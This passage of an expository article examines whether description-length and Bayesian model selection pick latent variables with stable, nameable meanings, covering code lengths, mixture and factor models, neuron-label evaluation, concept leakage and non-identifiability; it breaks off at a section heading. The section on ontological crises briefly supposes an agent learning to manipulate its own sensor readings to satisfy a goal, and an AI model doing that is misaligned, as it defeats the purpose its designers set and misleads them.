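# Interpretable latent variables under minimum description length and Bayesian model selection

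## Latent variables, description length and Bayesian evidence

Minimum description length and Bayesian model selection are closely related methods for choosing among statistical models of the same data. The first selects the model that allows the shortest description of the data, and the second selects the model that gave the data the highest probability before the data were observed. Statisticians use both to decide how complicated a model the data can support, for example how many groups a population contains, how many terms a curve needs, or which of a thousand measurements help with a prediction.

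Many such models contain latent variables, which nobody observes and which the model posits to explain the observed ones. Suppose a zoologist has measured a few hundred skulls but has no record of species or sex. A mixture model supposes that each skull belongs to one of a handful of unseen classes, each with its own typical measurements. The class z is the latent variable, and the probability of a skull's measurements x is a weighted sum over the classes:

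P(x) = Σ_z P(z) P(x | z)

A factor model has continuous latent variables instead of classes. It might explain a pupil's scores on twenty tests using two unobserved quantities, with each score a weighted sum of the two plus noise. The model represents these quantities only as numerical values, though someone may later interpret the first as skill with numbers and the second as skill with words.

Can ranking models by description length or Bayesian probability pick out those whose latent variables have stable, named meanings that people can inspect and follow over time? Does it do so any better than ranking hypotheses only by their length and predictions, with no meaning assigned to their internal parts?

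### Why a probability is a code length

In this theory, a description is a string of bits from which a receiver can recover the data exactly. The theory uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. If 0 stands for a, 10 for b and 11 for c, then 01011 can only mean abc.

Short codewords are scarce. Imagine an endless string of random bits. The chance that it begins with a particular codeword of L bits is 2^−L, and it cannot begin with two different codewords, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. The chances therefore add up to at most one:

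Σ_x 2^−L(x) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality, and it means that the quantities 2^−L(x) behave like probabilities. Conversely, for any probability distribution P there is a prefix code that uses −log₂ P(x) bits for x, up to rounding. Outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 get codewords of 1, 2 and 2 bits, as a, b and c did above. Rounding up to a whole number adds less than one bit to the entire message, so it can be ignored.

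A second reason to use this code is that, if the data come from P, the code with lengths −log₂ P(x) is shorter on average than a code built from any other distribution. Grünwald stresses in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that sender and receiver must always fix the code before they see the data. Otherwise, they could choose a code that gives the observed data set the codeword 1. With a code fixed in advance, the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a sequence of fair coin tosses is below one in a million, so a large saving is a sign of real regularity.

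### Two-part codes and the evidence

The oldest form of minimum description length sends a message in two parts. The first states a model M and the second states the data D with the model's help, and the preferred model is the one that minimises the total,

L(M) + L(D | M), where L(D | M) = −log₂ P(D | M).

Here M is a single distribution with specific parameter values. For the skulls, the first part would give the number of classes, the share of skulls in each, and the average and spread of each measurement within each class. More classes make this part longer but usually make the second part shorter, because the skulls then lie closer to their class averages.

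Stating a parameter more precisely lengthens the first part of the message but can shorten the second by improving the fit. The best spacing between the values the sender can state is of order 1/√n for n observations, which is also about the size of the error in estimating the parameter. This leaves roughly √n possible values, so specifying one takes about log₂ √n, or ½ log₂ n, bits.

The model with the shortest total message is also the most probable one if each model M has a prior probability proportional to 2^−L(M). By Bayes' theorem, a model's probability after seeing the data is proportional to P(M) P(D | M), and therefore to 2 raised to minus the total message length. Each bit saved doubles a model's probability relative to its rivals.

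Bayesian model selection usually compares whole families of distributions, such as "all mixtures with three classes", and quotes no parameter values. It averages over them instead. The Bayesian evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, is the probability that a family M gives the data after averaging over its parameters θ and its latent variables:

P(D | M) = ∫ w(θ) ∏_i [ Σ_z P(z | θ) P(x_i | z, θ) ] dθ

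The function w is a prior over parameter values. The inner sum runs over the possible classes of observation i, the product over all observations, and the integral over all parameter values. For continuous factors, an integral replaces the inner sum. The negative log₂ of the evidence is also a code length, so evidence and description length can both be expressed in bits.

For a countable set of parameter values, Grünwald shows that the Bayesian code is at least as short as the two-part code with the same prior. This is because the Bayesian code sums the prior-weighted likelihoods of all the parameter values, and that sum is at least as large as its largest term, which is all the two-part code uses. The same holds for latent variables. If two equally common classes explain a skull equally well, a message that names its class uses one bit on an arbitrary choice, and a code that sums over the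 classes saves that bit.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, describes a way to recover the bit even when the message names a value. The sender draws the value at random from its posterior distribution (its distribution given the data), using another message as the source of random bits. After decoding the data, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used, and so gets part of the other message without it being sent separately. Subtracting those bits leaves a net message length of exactly minus log₂ of the evidence.

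The integral is often hard to compute. For large n and well-behaved models there is a standard approximation, the Bayesian information criterion or BIC, which keeps only the best fit and the part of the correction that grows with n:

−log₂ P(D | M) ≈ −log₂ P(D | θ̂, M) + (k/2) log₂ n

Here θ̂ is the best-fitting parameters and k is their number, so each parameter adds ½ log₂ n bits, as in the two-part code. Mixtures and other latent variable models often violate the conditions for this penalty, and a different multiplier of log n then replaces k/2, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) explain in *You Are What You Eat*.

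### A coin tossed 100 times

A coin has come up heads k times in 100 tosses. One model holds that it is fair. It gives every sequence the probability 2^−100 and so always needs 100 bits. The rival holds that the coin has some fixed but unknown bias θ, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Its evidence has an exact form:

∫ θ^k (1−θ)^(100−k) dθ = 1 / (101 × C(100,k))

The code length is log₂(101 × C(100,k)) bits, where C(100,k) is the number of ways to place k heads among 100 tosses. These bits encode first the number of heads, which has 101 possible values, and then which of the C(100,k) arrangements occurred.

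| Heads | Fair coin | Best-fitting bias, free of charge | Two-part code, nine biases | Unknown bias, evidence | Unknown bias, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 103.2 | 103.0 | 103.3 |
| 60 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 100.3 | 100.1 | 100.4 |
| 70 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.5 |

The third column is not a usable code, because the receiver would have to know the bias without being told. The fourth allows only the biases 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and uses log₂ 9, about 3.2 bits, to specify one. At 60 heads the fair coin still has a slightly shorter code. From 61 heads the unknown bias has the shorter code, and at 70 it is shorter by 8.7 bits, which gives odds of about 430 to 1 if the two models were equally probable beforehand.

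The difference of roughly 3 bits between the third and fifth columns comes entirely from averaging the likelihood over θ, with no separate penalty for the second model's extra parameter. With 60 heads, the likelihood peaks at θ = 0.6, and only biases near 0.6 make the data at all probable. The average over the whole range from 0 to 1 is about an eighth of the peak, which accounts for the 3 bits. MacKay calls this ratio the Occam factor. In simple cases, it is the width of the range of parameter values that remain plausible given the data, divided by the width of the range that the prior allowed.

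The penalty depends on the prior and not just on the number of parameters, because a model needs more bits to encode the data when it spreads its probability over many data sets that did not occur. If the prior on the coin's bias had been uniform between 0.5 and 0.7 only, encoding the flips with 60 heads would have taken about 97.9 bits, fewer than under the fair-coin model.

The penalty builds up toss by toss. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first toss, times that of the second given the first, and so on, so the code length is the sum of the penalties for successive predictions. After h heads in m tosses, the model with the uniform prior gives the next head a probability of (h+1)/(m+2). This probability starts at one half and settles near 0.6 as the tosses come in. Someone who knew the bias from the start would need 97.1 bits. The model needs 3 more because it has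 to learn the bias from the tosses.

The effect can be enormous in richer problems. MacKay compares two theories of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. In the first, each number is the last plus a fixed integer. In the second, each is a cubic function of the last, with fractions as coefficients. Both can fit the four numbers perfectly. With equal prior odds and plausible ranges for the unknowns, the first theory is about forty million times as probable as the second, because the second could have produced so many other sequences.

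### Seal skulls and time series

Message length was first used in statistics to solve a latent variable problem. In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) sought a way to sort objects into classes without relying on an arbitrary measure of similarity, and proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the shortest record of all the measurements. Their message contained the number of classes, a dictionary of class names, a description of each class, and, for every object, the name of its class and its measurements in a code suited to that class. They observed that minimising the total length is equivalent to choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Adding classes would always shorten the message if it left out the dictionary and class descriptions. Including them gives the total length a minimum, which determines the number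 of classes.

Wallace and Boulton tried their program on about 30 measurements of 217 seal skulls from six species. The program was not given the animals' sex or place of capture. It found seven classes, which matched the larger groups of males and females within the species fairly well. It could not separate two of the species, whose average measurements seldom differed by more than 0.3 standard deviations, and it put about half of one group of 15 males, the younger ones, among the females. The "names" in the program's dictionary were only code labels, so Wallace and Boulton identified the classes by comparing them with the zoologists' own table.

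The principle got its present name ten years later, when Rissanen (1978) applied the same idea to time series in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*. The number of digits needed to write down a series depends on the assumed model, so minimising that number yields estimates of both the model's structure, such as how many terms it has, and its numerical parameters. According to Grünwald, Rissanen knew of Wallace's work but developed his ideas mostly independently.

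### Where the two methods differ

MacKay holds that description length and Bayesian model comparison differ little. Any set of code lengths defines a prior and any prior defines code lengths, so each method can always be read as the other, and he sees no apparent advantage in the coding version except for teaching. This seems right for two-part codes. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes how the modern theory has moved further from Bayesian comparison. For each family of distributions, the theory now requires one code that does nearly as well on any data as the best member of the family, and averaging over a prior is only one way to build such a code.

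Another method, the normalised maximum likelihood code, takes the best-fitting probability for every possible data set and divides it by the sum of all of them, so that the results add up to one. This minimises the worst-case excess in code length over the best fit. For the 100 tosses, that excess is 3.7 bits whatever the sequence. With the uniform prior, the excess is 3.0 bits at 60 heads but 6.7 bits at 100 heads. For large samples and regular models, the Bayesian code length under the Jeffreys prior becomes indistinguishable from the normalised one.

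The methods also differ in what a weight on a model means. A high Bayesian prior expresses the belief that a model is true, or at least that acting as if it were true will give the best predictions. Grünwald and Roos replace the prior with a "luckiness function", which need not sum to one. A high weight then expresses the hope that the data will suit the model, in which case a small sample will be enough for good predictions. If the data don't suit it, good predictions will require a larger sample. Someone can therefore favour models with few variables while expecting that a larger model will eventually be selected. Minimum description length also does not assume that any candidate model is true. Rissanen regarded models as languages for describing regularities in data, and noise as whatever a given model leaves uncompressed.

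Neither method escapes the choice of the first term, L(M). Grünwald points out that a hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. Enough data will usually overcome any fixed code, but at realistic sample sizes the choice can decide the winner. The modern theory removes much of the arbitrariness within a family of distributions, and for a handful of families one can simply treat all of them alike. With a very large number of candidates, somebody has to decide which will be cheap to state. (The most general decision admits every computer program and charges each by its length.)

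Grünwald and Roos give a typical example, a regression in which any subset of m variables may matter. Their code specifies the number of relevant variables and then which ones they are, the same form as the message for the coin. With 1,000 candidate variables, identifying 3 relevant ones takes about 37 bits, and identifying 300 takes about 886. The difference of 849 bits comes entirely from the language the statistician chose for describing models, not from the data.

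## What it takes for a latent variable to have a stable, named meaning

The 1,000 candidate variables in that regression already had names because somebody had chosen to measure them, but a latent variable starts as an unnamed column of numbers produced by fitting the model. Wallace and Boulton could identify their seven classes of seal skulls only by comparing them with the zoologists' table. Whether such a comparison gives a variable a lasting meaning depends on several separate things, and people use the word "interpretable" for all of them.

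### Five requirements

A latent variable is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it, apart from harmless changes such as the order in which the model lists its classes. The factors in a model that explains twenty test scores by two factors may not be identifiable. One version of the model has a factor for skill with numbers and another for skill with words. A rotation turns these into general ability and the difference between the two skills, without changing the probability of any set of scores. If the fitting program always uses the same built-in rule to choose the first version, it returns skill with numbers and skill with words on every run. People can name and follow both factors, and the model predicts scores from them, but the data still provide no reason to prefer this pair to the other.

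A latent variable is stable if refitting recovers it with a different random start, sample or model size. If 1% of all skulls belong to a very distinctive species, that class is identifiable, because unlimited data would make it unmistakable. But a sample of 200 skulls contains about two of them on average, and roughly one such sample in seven contains none. A zoologist whose model already includes the class can name it and keep it as new skulls arrive, while a colleague who fits a new model to other skulls may never find it.

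A name is a short description from which a person or program can predict the variable's values. A mixture model might reliably separate two groups of skulls by a faint combination of thirty measurements that no zoologist recognises. This grouping would improve the model's predictions, and anyone could match it between versions of the model by checking which skulls belong to each group, but nobody would have a word for it. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes a subtler case, in which a variable depends on a single familiar property but its values are arbitrarily shuffled, so people cannot tell which value means what. The paper compares naming to turning knobs, where a person changes one property of an object at a time and watches which variable responds. For a property's name to apply to a variable, the variable must respond only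 to that property, and its average value must steadily rise or steadily fall as the property increases.

A variable is trackable if people can recognise it after someone updates or replaces the model. The seven skull classes could meet every other requirement and still fail this one, because a better theory might describe skulls by continuous growth curves instead of classes.

The last requirement is that the model uses the variable, so that changing its value changes the predictions in the way the name implies. Failures are easy to miss in neural networks, which may encode information they do not use. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by swapping values. For example, a network might correctly complete "The year after 2023 is" and contain a neuron (one of its internal units) named "years". The experimenter records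 the neuron's value while the network processes the same sentence with a different year, inserts that value into the original run, and checks whether the answer changes to match. Even if the neuron is active only on years, the swap may not change the answer.

### How people test a name

To test a name, a person or language model looks at examples on which the variable is active and writes a description. A second person or model uses only that description to predict where the variable will be active in other examples. A program then scores how well the predictions match the variable's actual activity.

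*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the whole procedure. GPT-4 named all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2, and predicted their activity from the names. Each name's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. According to OpenAI's announcement, the vast majority of the names scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also warned that some neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for.

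A name can be too broad or too narrow, and a test can easily miss one of these errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the three pets. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the name, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the name that activate the neuron. The last column divides the number of pictures that do both by the number that do at least one.

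| Name | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Looking only at pictures that activate a neuron measures recall, which cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by deleting half of a correct concept's labels or adding wrong ones. Only five methods, including overlap and correlation, reliably gave the damaged labels a lower score. Correlation failed, however, when the examples were a mixture of the strongest activations and random text.

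Bills and colleagues scored each name on five texts that strongly activated the neuron and five random texts. Huang and colleagues show that a wrong name can get a perfect score this way. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is named "the years 2000 and 2001", so that the name is wrong half the time. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts reveals the error is about half a percent, and otherwise the name can get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 names that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on sentences written to fit each name. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron named for days of the week was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday. They also swapped neuron activations between inputs and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their names implied.

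### Names that fit the strongest activations and little else

Later work has mostly named the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to describe than neurons, but their names still tend to be too broad. *FADE*, by Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), describes a feature named "belt" that is active on the phrase "under someone's belt". The name seems to fit the natural text that activates the feature, but new sentences about belts do not activate it.

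A feature's description can be wrong partly because of the examples used to write it. If "Tom" appears in the data only after "Hello", we can't tell from the data whether a feature responds to the name or to the greeting, and either description will pass a test on the same data. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned descriptions into exact search patterns. About half the features tested had nearly perfect descriptions, and the rest had descriptions that were too broad, to varying degrees.

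Sometimes a variable is active on some texts but not on other, similar ones, and no short name would fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using feature names, so that a bad name couldn't affect the result. They showed a language model some texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features whose names had scored highly, 82, or about 6%, were active on half of the new texts or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. In larger dictionaries, features were active on a smaller share of the new texts on average.

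These failures are more common when the same meaning appears in an unfamiliar form. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, with an exact conversion between the two. He chose features whose names described a sentence's content and that were active on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In a late layer of the network, these features missed 7.3% of English rewordings, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. Choosing the features by their response to English and Russian exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian, but cannot explain the gap between the two scripts. One feature named "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the Cyrillic Serbian one, a failure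 that a user could not predict from the name alone.

A high score on the tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, is weak evidence that a feature's name carries information (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*). In these tests, a language model reads a name and a short passage with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the name. The passages that activated a feature nearly always had the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that ignores the name and answers yes whenever the middle word is marked was therefore right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program code. Under a more cautious assumption about their positions, the rule still reached 88.0%. The names do carry information,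 however. When Chen removed the positional clue by cutting ordinary text at random places, a model predicted activity with a correlation of 0.331 using the right names and 0.013 using shuffled names.

The scores also depend on which test examples are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with fresh examples from the same collection of text. Average scores hardly changed, but for three of the four scoring methods, the ten best-named features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another little more than expected by chance. Rewording a name had much less effect for most methods. Newer protocols are designed to be harder to satisfy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes test examples from the whole range of activation strengths and adds texts on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature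 is active.

Those near neighbours matter because a name can predict a variable well without distinguishing it from them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found that 82.1% of 722 hand-named features shared their name with at least one other. The name "plural nouns" was given to 101 features. Someone looking for a particular one of these in a new model would need more than its name.

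Examples can partly convey what a latent variable means, as a name would. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction in another network's activations. Running that network on the text shows whether it worked, without relying on a judge. For 334 directions built from known concepts, a judge shown eight of these texts picked the right concept from ten options 95.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for texts found by searching a large collection. However, a language model described sparse autoencoder features less well from the generated texts than from found ones. A reader also can't infer from a text that activates a direction what else would activate it.

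### Concept leakage

A name that predicts exactly when a variable is active may still leave out some of the information the variable carries. Concept leakage occurs when a variable labelled with one concept also contains information about others. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns variables for the shape and size of a small white figure from pictures in which the figure is always at the centre. In later pictures, the figure's position varies, and a second program classifies it as nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. The program does better than chance, although it receives only the shape and size variables.

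Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the named variables M improve the best possible prediction of a label Y that depends only on properties outside their names:

Λ = max E[log₂ q(Y | M)] − max E[log₂ r(Y)]

Here q predicts the label from the variables and r predicts it without them. With logarithms to base 2, the leakage Λ is the average number of bits per label that a sender saves if the receiver has the variables. A label with two equally common values takes one bit to send. If the shape and size variables lead q to give one corner a probability of 80% each time, and that corner is correct 80% of the time, the label takes an average of 0.72 bits and the leakage is 0.28 bits. Leakage is zero if the variables contain no information about properties outside their names.

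A test of names can miss leakage. Suppose a variable called "red" is active on every red object and on nothing else, but is stronger when the object is near the top of the picture. The name passes any test based only on whether the variable is active. If the model's output depends on the variable's strength, it will be misleading to say that the model selected an object because it was red.

### Following a variable into a new model

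Tracking a variable becomes urgent when somebody has stated a goal or a question in terms of it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers replace the model with a quantum one that may contain no atoms. The new model may predict better, but the goal no longer refers to anything in it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

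One option is to define the agent's goals only by what it observes, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. This would also work with opaque hypotheses, which people judge only by their length and predictions. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

His alternative is to translate between the models. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and then learns that there are five. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. De Blanc looks for a table of probabilities φ that turns new places into old ones, and another, ψ, that turns old places into new ones. If T gives the effect of a step in each model, the tables should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

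T_new ≈ ψ T_old φ and T_old ≈ φ T_new ψ

In words, translating into the other model, predicting there and translating back should give the same result as predicting directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. The best of ten computer searches gave this φ, in which each column shows where one new place goes:

| Old place | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
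| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The goal of standing at the right end translates exactly, with a value of 1 at new place 5 and 0 elsewhere. A goal of standing at old place 3 would become a value of 1 at new place 4 and about one half at new place 3. The ends are easy to track because the agent can see them, whereas the places between them differ only in their number of steps from each end. The translation is least accurate for the middle place. If the agent is certain that it is in the middle, translating this belief into the old model and back leaves only 28% of the probability there.

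De Blanc presents the method as a first step. It requires models with a finite number of states and unchanged sensors and actions, and the search becomes impractical for large models. A good translation may not exist, and guaranteeing one would require conditions on the variables themselves.

### A definition by symmetries

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) proposes replacing the many informal meanings of "interpretable" with four conditions. Each requires that some change of representation leave something else unchanged.

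Their basic condition is inference equivariance. A user translates the model's input into familiar terms and predicts the output with a mental model. The result must be the same as if the model had computed the output and the user had translated that:

translate(model(x)) = mental model(translate(x))

Nobody could check this for every input, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible values, about 10^30. Information invariance therefore requires the model to pass its input through a much smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the output. Concept-closure invariance restricts the translations. "Black" may become the French "noir", because both words refer to the same objects, but it may not become "un". Structural invariance requires that the user be able to follow the kind of calculation that leads from concepts to output. A model that tends to answer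 yes when exactly one of two inputs is on fails this requirement if the user is a student who can only add up weighted inputs, but can meet it if the user is a researcher with a richer set of mental models.

Some researchers hold that interpretability depends too much on the user and the task to have a general mathematical definition. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four conditions explicitly include the user. They hypothesize that the four conditions are enough, but admit that further properties may require more conditions.

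The proposal covers names well, and more strictly than the usual tests do, because it applies to every object rather than a sample. It also covers use, because the model must compute its output from the named concepts. Leakage would violate inference equivariance whenever the extra information changed the output, because a user who knew only the named concept would then predict wrongly. But all four conditions apply to one fitted model and one user, so they do not require a variable to reappear in a second fit or persist in a successor model. De Blanc's criterion has much the same form as inference equivariance, with the old model in place of the user, so a similar condition could perhaps cover tracking. The four conditions do not ensure identifiability, because a user who understands both skill with numbers and general ability could accept either version of the test-score model under all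 of them, even though the data cannot distinguish the two versions.

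## Why equal scores can leave the latent variables undetermined

No sample of pupils, however large, is enough to determine whether the test-score model should use skill with numbers and skill with words or the rotated pair of factors. The form of the model selection score causes the same problem in many other latent variable models.

Of the two parts of a description length, L(M) and L(D | M), the second depends only on the distribution that the model gives to the data. Suppose that models M₁ and M₂ have different latent variables but the same distribution. Their data terms cancel, and for every data set the difference between their total lengths is

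L(M₁) − L(M₂)

When two models compress the data equally well, any difference in their total description lengths comes from the code for the models themselves, which was chosen before seeing any data. In Bayesian terms, their marginal likelihoods are equal, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The two models tie unless the code or prior already favors one.

Both versions of the test-score model belong to the two-factor family, and the evidence for the whole family averages over both. It can show that two factors describe the scores better than one or three do, but it can't be used to choose between the two versions.

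*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example. A computer simulates a coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the ratio is about 0.25, but μ could be 0.25 with σ equal to 1, or 25 with σ equal to 100, so nobody can learn the scale of the hidden number from the tosses.

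### Rotating two factors

Suppose that pupils take four tests. Each score is a weighted sum of two independent Gaussian factors with variance 1, plus enough noise to give the score a variance of 1 as well. The weights are called loadings. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees replaces skill with numbers, f₁, and skill with words, f₂, by general ability, (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and the difference, (f₂ − f₁)/√2. The loadings change to match:

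| Test | Numbers | Words | General ability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | −0.566 |
| Vocabulary | 0 | 0.6 | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| Reading | 0 | 0.6 | 0.424 | 0.424 |

The covariance of two tests is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other. For arithmetic and algebra, this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 before the rotation and 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 after it. For vocabulary and reading it is 0.36 both times, and for arithmetic and vocabulary it is 0 before and 0.24 − 0.24 = 0 after. The noise also stays the same. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two versions give every possible set of scores the same probability. But a pupil whose two skills are both one standard deviation above average in the first version has a general ability of 1.41 and a difference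 of 0 in the second. Rotating by any other angle would give another pair of factors with the same covariances.

Suppose a code uses one bit per loading to mark whether it is zero, and another ½ log₂ n bits to give the value of each non-zero loading. With 1,000 pupils, each value takes 4.98 bits. The original version has four non-zero loadings and the rotated version has eight, so the original is 4 × 4.98 = 19.9 bits shorter. This difference corresponds to odds of a million to one, but none of it comes from the pupils' scores. If a statistician instead encoded the sum and the difference of each test's two loadings, each divided by √2, the zeros would appear in the rotated version, which would then be shorter by the same 19.9 bits.

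| Code or prior for the loadings | Advantage of the original version |
|---|---|
| Gaussian prior, equally wide for every loading | 0 bits |
| Prior that falls by a factor of e for each unit of a loading's size | 1.7 bits |
| Zeros cheap, other loadings 4.98 bits each | 19.9 bits |
| The same code, applied to sums and differences | −19.9 bits |

The Gaussian prior produces an exact tie because it depends only on the sum of the squared loadings, which is 2 in both versions. A preference for zeros is a choice about the language for describing models. It may be a sensible choice, and a grammar of named parts would build in such preferences deliberately.

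The ambiguity remains with many tasks instead of many tests. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) considers a set of prediction tasks that all depend on the same few directions in the input. If the tasks are varied enough, they determine the space these directions span, but any rotation of the directions within that space fits equally well.

### Reordering the classes of a mixture

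In a mixture model of seal skulls, swapping the descriptions and shares of two classes leaves the probability of every skull unchanged. Seven classes can be ordered in 7! = 5,040 ways, and if the prior treats all classes alike, the posterior has a matching copy of each peak for every order. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analyzers with an Unknown Number of Components* (2017) notes that factors can also switch sign. A program that samples from the posterior may jump between the copies, which is called label switching. Averaging over enough draws then gives every class the same typical measurements. The software package *label.switching* (2015) relabels the classes in each draw afterwards so that each label keeps referring to the same class.

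Label switching can also distort the score. One way to estimate the evidence uses the posterior density at a chosen point. If the sampler has visited only one of the K! copies, this density comes out K! times too high and the evidence K! times too low. *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (2008) traces the discovery of this error to an experiment by Radford Neal. The log evidence is 12.3 bits too low for seven classes and 9.5 bits too low for six, which biases a comparison by 2.8 bits against the seven-class model. *Approximating the marginal likelihood in mixture models* (2008) corrects the estimate by averaging over the orders of the class labels. *Efficiently Computed Marginal Likelihoods for Multivariate Mixture Models* (2025) uses an estimator whose value does not depend on the order.

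Reordering the classes doesn't change their meaning, because a zoologist can match them by the skulls they contain. If each class has its own Gaussian distribution, unlimited data determine everything about the mixture except the order of its classes. Other mixtures leave more undetermined, as in this example adapted from Squires and Ravikumar (2026), *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. Suppose half of all skulls have a crest, and no other feature has been recorded. In one model, three quarters of the skulls belong to class A, two thirds of which have a crest, and the rest belong to class B, which never has one. In a second model, half belong to class C, which always has a crest, and half to class D, which never does. Both models give a crest a probability of one half. For a skull without a crest, the first model gives A and B equal probability, while the second gives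 D a probability of one. The models differ in how much of the variation they attribute to the classes and how much to chance within a class.

### Any smooth mixing function

Neural networks can combine latent variables nonlinearly, which leaves far more freedom in choosing those variables than a rotation does. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. A model could use height and each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Every percentile is equally likely at any height, so these two variables are independent, and together they determine the weight. But weight and each person's height percentile among people of the same weight would work just as well.

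Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this construction to Georges Darmois in 1952. It can start from any smooth combination of the observations, and it always produces a second variable that is independent of the first. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999. Since each variable can then be transformed to have any distribution, assumptions about the shapes of the distributions do not help determine the latent variables. According to *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), the construction produces independent variables even when the true sources were dependent.

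Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for models that aim to give each underlying property its own variable. For any two or more independent continuous latent variables z, infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though each new variable depends on every old one almost everywhere. One such function uses percentiles to convert each variable to a Gaussian one, rotates the Gaussian variables, and converts them back. A network that generates images from z can generate the same images from f(z) by first applying the inverse of f. A learning method therefore cannot identify the original variables from the images alone.

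Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment, because the theorem does not imply that training will find the wrong variables. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few latent variables and rebuild it from them. They used six training objectives, six strengths of the penalty that each objective adds, and seven sets of images with known properties, such as shape and position. They ran each combination with 50 random seeds, then used six measures to score how well the learned variables separated the known properties.

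The training objective explained 37% of the variation in these scores on average. The objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

The researchers also tried to pick out the good runs without using the true properties. They compared models by how accurately they rebuilt images and by the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the logarithm of the evidence and is what the standard form of these networks maximises. Some correlations appeared, but they followed no consistent pattern. Choosing settings using the true properties worked better. On the same images and with the same measure, a setting chosen this way did at least as well as a random one 80.7% of the time under a new seed. This fell to 59.3% on a different set of images.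 The experiment tested the lower bound rather than the evidence itself, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that calculating the evidence exactly would work better.

### Restricting the candidates

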